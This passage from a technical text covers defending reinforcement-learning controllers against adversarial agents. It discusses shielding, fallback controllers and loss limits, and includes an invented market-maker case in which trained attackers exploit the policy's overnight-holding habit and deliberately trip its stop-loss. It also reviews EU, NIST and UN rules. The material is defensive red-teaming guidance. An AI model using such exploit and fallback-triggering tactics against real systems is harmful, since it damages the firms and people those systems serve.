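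Simple limits and fallback controllers don't require recognising the attacker. In *shielding*, a separate program checks each action against a safety rule and replaces any that would break it. The *Simplex architecture*, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, pairs a complex controller with a simpler one that engineers can analyse thoroughly. A switch gives control to the simpler one before the system reaches a state it can't recover from.

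Both methods need a set $G$ of states from which the system can still be kept safe. In the notation of the Markov game, the policy may take action $a_\nu$ in state $s$ only if

$$T(s, a_\alpha, a_\nu) \in G \quad \text{for every } a_\alpha \in A_{\text{assumed}},$$

where $A_{\text{assumed}}$ contains everything the designers think the other agent might do. If the outcome is partly random, every possible next state has to lie in $G$.

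The guarantee depends on the assumed maximum speed of people near the robot. Suppose a delivery robot moves at 1.5 metres per second, takes 0.2 seconds to react and brakes at 2 metres per second squared. It needs 0.86 metres and 0.95 seconds to stop. If someone walks towards it at 1.5 metres per second, it must start braking when they are about 2.3 metres away to stop before they meet. For someone running at 4 metres per second, the distance is about 4.7 metres. A robot that allows for runners could hardly move on a busy pavement, but if it allows only for walkers, it is no longer guaranteed to stop in time when someone runs at it.

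A fallback should be simple so that it is easier to verify. Gleave and colleagues found formal verification practical only in simple environments with few kinds of disturbance. Simple rules can still have gaps, as KataGo's rule against passing too early did.

Query limits, like those in the first layer of Facebook's spam defence, can slow down an attacker who has no copy of the policy. They do nothing against someone who practises on a downloaded program or a purchased car, and an attacker can evade them by spreading queries over many accounts. Tseng and colleagues suggest tracking a user's earlier attempts or updating the victim policy while someone is trying to learn an exploit, but they did not test either defence.

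Switching between several policies makes the next action harder to predict, but an attacker can train against the whole mixture if it stays fixed. Switching also requires policies that fail in different ways to be effective. For example, switching between the versions of KataGo from the nine rounds would not have stopped the last attacker. Updating the policies is more useful when it happens faster than an attacker can adapt, but each update needs its own tests.

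Loss limits work even if nobody has detected the attack. A trading firm can cap what the policy loses in a day and what any one trader can win from it. An attacker can stay just below a daily cap for months, so the firm also needs limits over longer periods. The deployer of a physical system can set similar caps on speed or force, but stopping the system at the limit can't undo an injury.

A human supervisor can recognise some tricks that the policy misses, as an amateur Go player could with KataGo's ring-shaped groups of stones. The supervisor must have enough time to act and must not rely on the policy's own confidence. Staff who monitor dozens of cars, or trades made in milliseconds, can't intervene in time, but they can stop the attack from being repeated.

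Many of these safeguards work by stopping the system, which may be what an attacker wants. A rival trader benefits when a market maker withdraws, and a thief would prefer a delivery robot to stand still. The team should therefore train some attackers that are rewarded only for triggering the fallback. Where possible, the system should keep operating in a reduced form instead of stopping, for example by driving slowly to a safer place or trading in small amounts.

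### A hypothetical market maker

In this invented example, a trading firm wants to replace the hand-written program that prices 30 thinly traded shares with a deep reinforcement learning policy. The policy's weights will stay fixed for three months at a time.

The policy observes the order book, recent trades, the time of day and its own holdings. Any trader can influence the first two. When the firm blanks out orders behind the best price, profits barely change, so it retrains the policy without those orders, which removes one easy way to spoof it.

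The firm defines two failures: one trader wins more than €2,000 from the policy in a day, or someone's orders make it stop quoting prices for more than ten minutes. It then discovers that a former contractor may still have an earlier version of the policy, so it lets its test attackers query the network.

Twelve attackers each train for up to 50 GPU-days. They do better than a random trader with the same starting money, which loses an average of €350 a day.

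| Attacker's starting point | Runs that succeed | Cheapest success | Average gain per day in successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 0 of 4 | – | – |
| A hand-written spoofing routine | 1 of 4 | 31 GPU-days | €2,600 |
| An attack on the previous policy | 3 of 4 | 6 GPU-days | €4,100 |

At $1 per GPU-hour, six GPU-days cost $144, far less than the attacker wins in a day. The firm stops the release. It would have found nothing if it had trained only from random weights.

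The successful attackers exploit the policy's tendency to avoid holding shares overnight. They sell it shares until late afternoon, wait for it to cut its prices, and buy the shares back. An experienced trader who watches the recordings repeats the attack by hand on the second day. The firm retrains the policy and adds a rule that limits how far its prices may move in ten minutes.

It then trains 12 new attackers, and all of them fail. The strongest wins no more than €2,000 on any of 1,000 independent simulated days, so its chance of winning more than that on a given day is below 0.3% at 95% confidence. But after only 12 failed training runs, the chance that another run of the same kind would succeed could still be as high as 22%. Skilled traders also spend two weeks trying to exploit the new version and find no repeatable trick.

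Next, the firm switches on the safeguards, including one that stops the policy for the day after it loses €10,000. It trains attackers to keep the policy inactive for as long as possible. One of them moves prices against the policy's stock and triggers the limit by 10:30. This costs the attacker €1,500, because other traders gain most of what the policy loses. A competing market maker might pay that to have the market to itself.

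The firm changes the safeguard so that when the limit is reached, a simple program takes over and trades small amounts at cautious prices. The firm attacks this program too, because Timber Hill's pricing rule was exploitable even though it was simple. The best attacker wins €200 a day from the program, a loss the firm accepts.

A trader who wins €1,900 a day would take €114,000 over 60 trading days without reaching the €2,000 threshold, so the firm adds a monthly limit for each trader and looks for groups of accounts with the same trading pattern. It then releases the policy in five of the 30 shares and caps total losses at an amount it can afford.

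Three months later, engineers retrain the policy on recent prices. All the old attackers fail against the new version, but the firm still trains 12 new attackers against it before releasing it.

### What rules and guidance require

Article 15 of the EU AI Act covers the accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity of high-risk AI systems. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed its application to 2 December 2027 for systems in the Act's Annex III, which lists sensitive uses, and to 2 August 2028 for those in Annex I, which covers regulated products.

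According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, high-risk systems must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, particularly those arising from interaction with people or other systems. They must also resist "unauthorised third parties" who exploit vulnerabilities to change how the system performs. Where appropriate, protection must cover inputs designed to make the model err. The posture of the blocker lying on the ground fits this description well, since it makes the runner fall.

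Whether Article 15 covers a rival trader who manipulates the firm's policy depends on the meaning of "unauthorised". The trader has permission to trade but not to manipulate the policy. Article 15 covers this attacker if the word refers to the manipulation, but may not if it refers to being in the market at all. The phrase "vulnerabilities to attacks by third parties" appears in the introduction to the amending regulation without "unauthorised", which supports the broader reading but doesn't settle the question.

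Nolte et al., in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), conclude that the Act's robustness and cybersecurity requirements both demand resilience against disruptions to performance, and identify shortcomings in the provisions. Article 15 sets no minimum test. It requires providers to declare accuracy levels in the instructions for use, but an accurate average can hide a repeatable exploit. It also lists fail-safe plans as a way to achieve robustness, but does not address attackers who want to trigger them.

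Few of the systems in the earlier sections would fall directly under Article 15. Annex III includes safety components of electricity supply, so it could cover a learned grid controller. It doesn't include share trading, although separate EU rules require trading firms to test their algorithms and to be able to cancel all their orders at once. The Act excludes purely military systems. Cars and civil aircraft come under Section B of Annex I, where sector rules apply instead of most of the Act's direct requirements.

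The 2026 regulation moved machinery into Section B as well, which probably affects delivery robots. The Commission must add equivalent requirements to the machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028.

High-risk systems on the market before the new dates can generally stay there without meeting the requirements until their design changes significantly. An owner who retrains a policy to remove an exploit might therefore have to meet the full requirements, which they could have avoided by leaving the exploit in place. The regulation's introduction doesn't specify whether such retraining counts as a significant change.

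In the United States, NIST's guidance on attacks against machine learning is voluntary. NIST says that it covers all viable learning methods, including reinforcement learning. Its index of attack types has no entry for hostile behaviour by another agent. The closest is *evasion*, which it describes as modifying the samples a model receives. For predictive systems, it lists six capabilities an attacker might have:

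- control of the training data
- control of the model
- control of the test data
- limited control over labels
- control of the source code
- the ability to query the model

The guidance's list does not include an attacker taking part in the same environment. A team that follows the list too literally could protect its data and software but never test against a hostile opponent. The guidance does say that defences need testing against strong adaptive attacks, and that applies equally here.

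Automated-driving rules treat other road users mainly as a safety matter. UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, requires that the system cause no reasonably foreseeable and preventable collisions. It is unclear whether a trained attacker's behaviour is reasonably foreseeable, though its foreseeability would be harder to deny once someone had published the attack. UN Regulation No. 155 covers cybersecurity but concentrates on the vehicle's software, electronics and communications.

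The original version of the lane-keeping regulation shows how a precise safety test can leave room for an attacker. The system had to avoid a slower car cutting in ahead if the time left before a collision was more than

$$\frac{v_{\text{rel}}}{2 \times 6} + 0.35 \text{ seconds},$$

where $v_{\text{rel}}$ is the difference in speed in metres per second. For a difference of 10, this is about 1.2 seconds. The requirement assumed that the other car's sideways movement had been visible for at least 0.72 seconds and that the car kept a constant speed. A driver who cuts in and then brakes deliberately falls outside this test.
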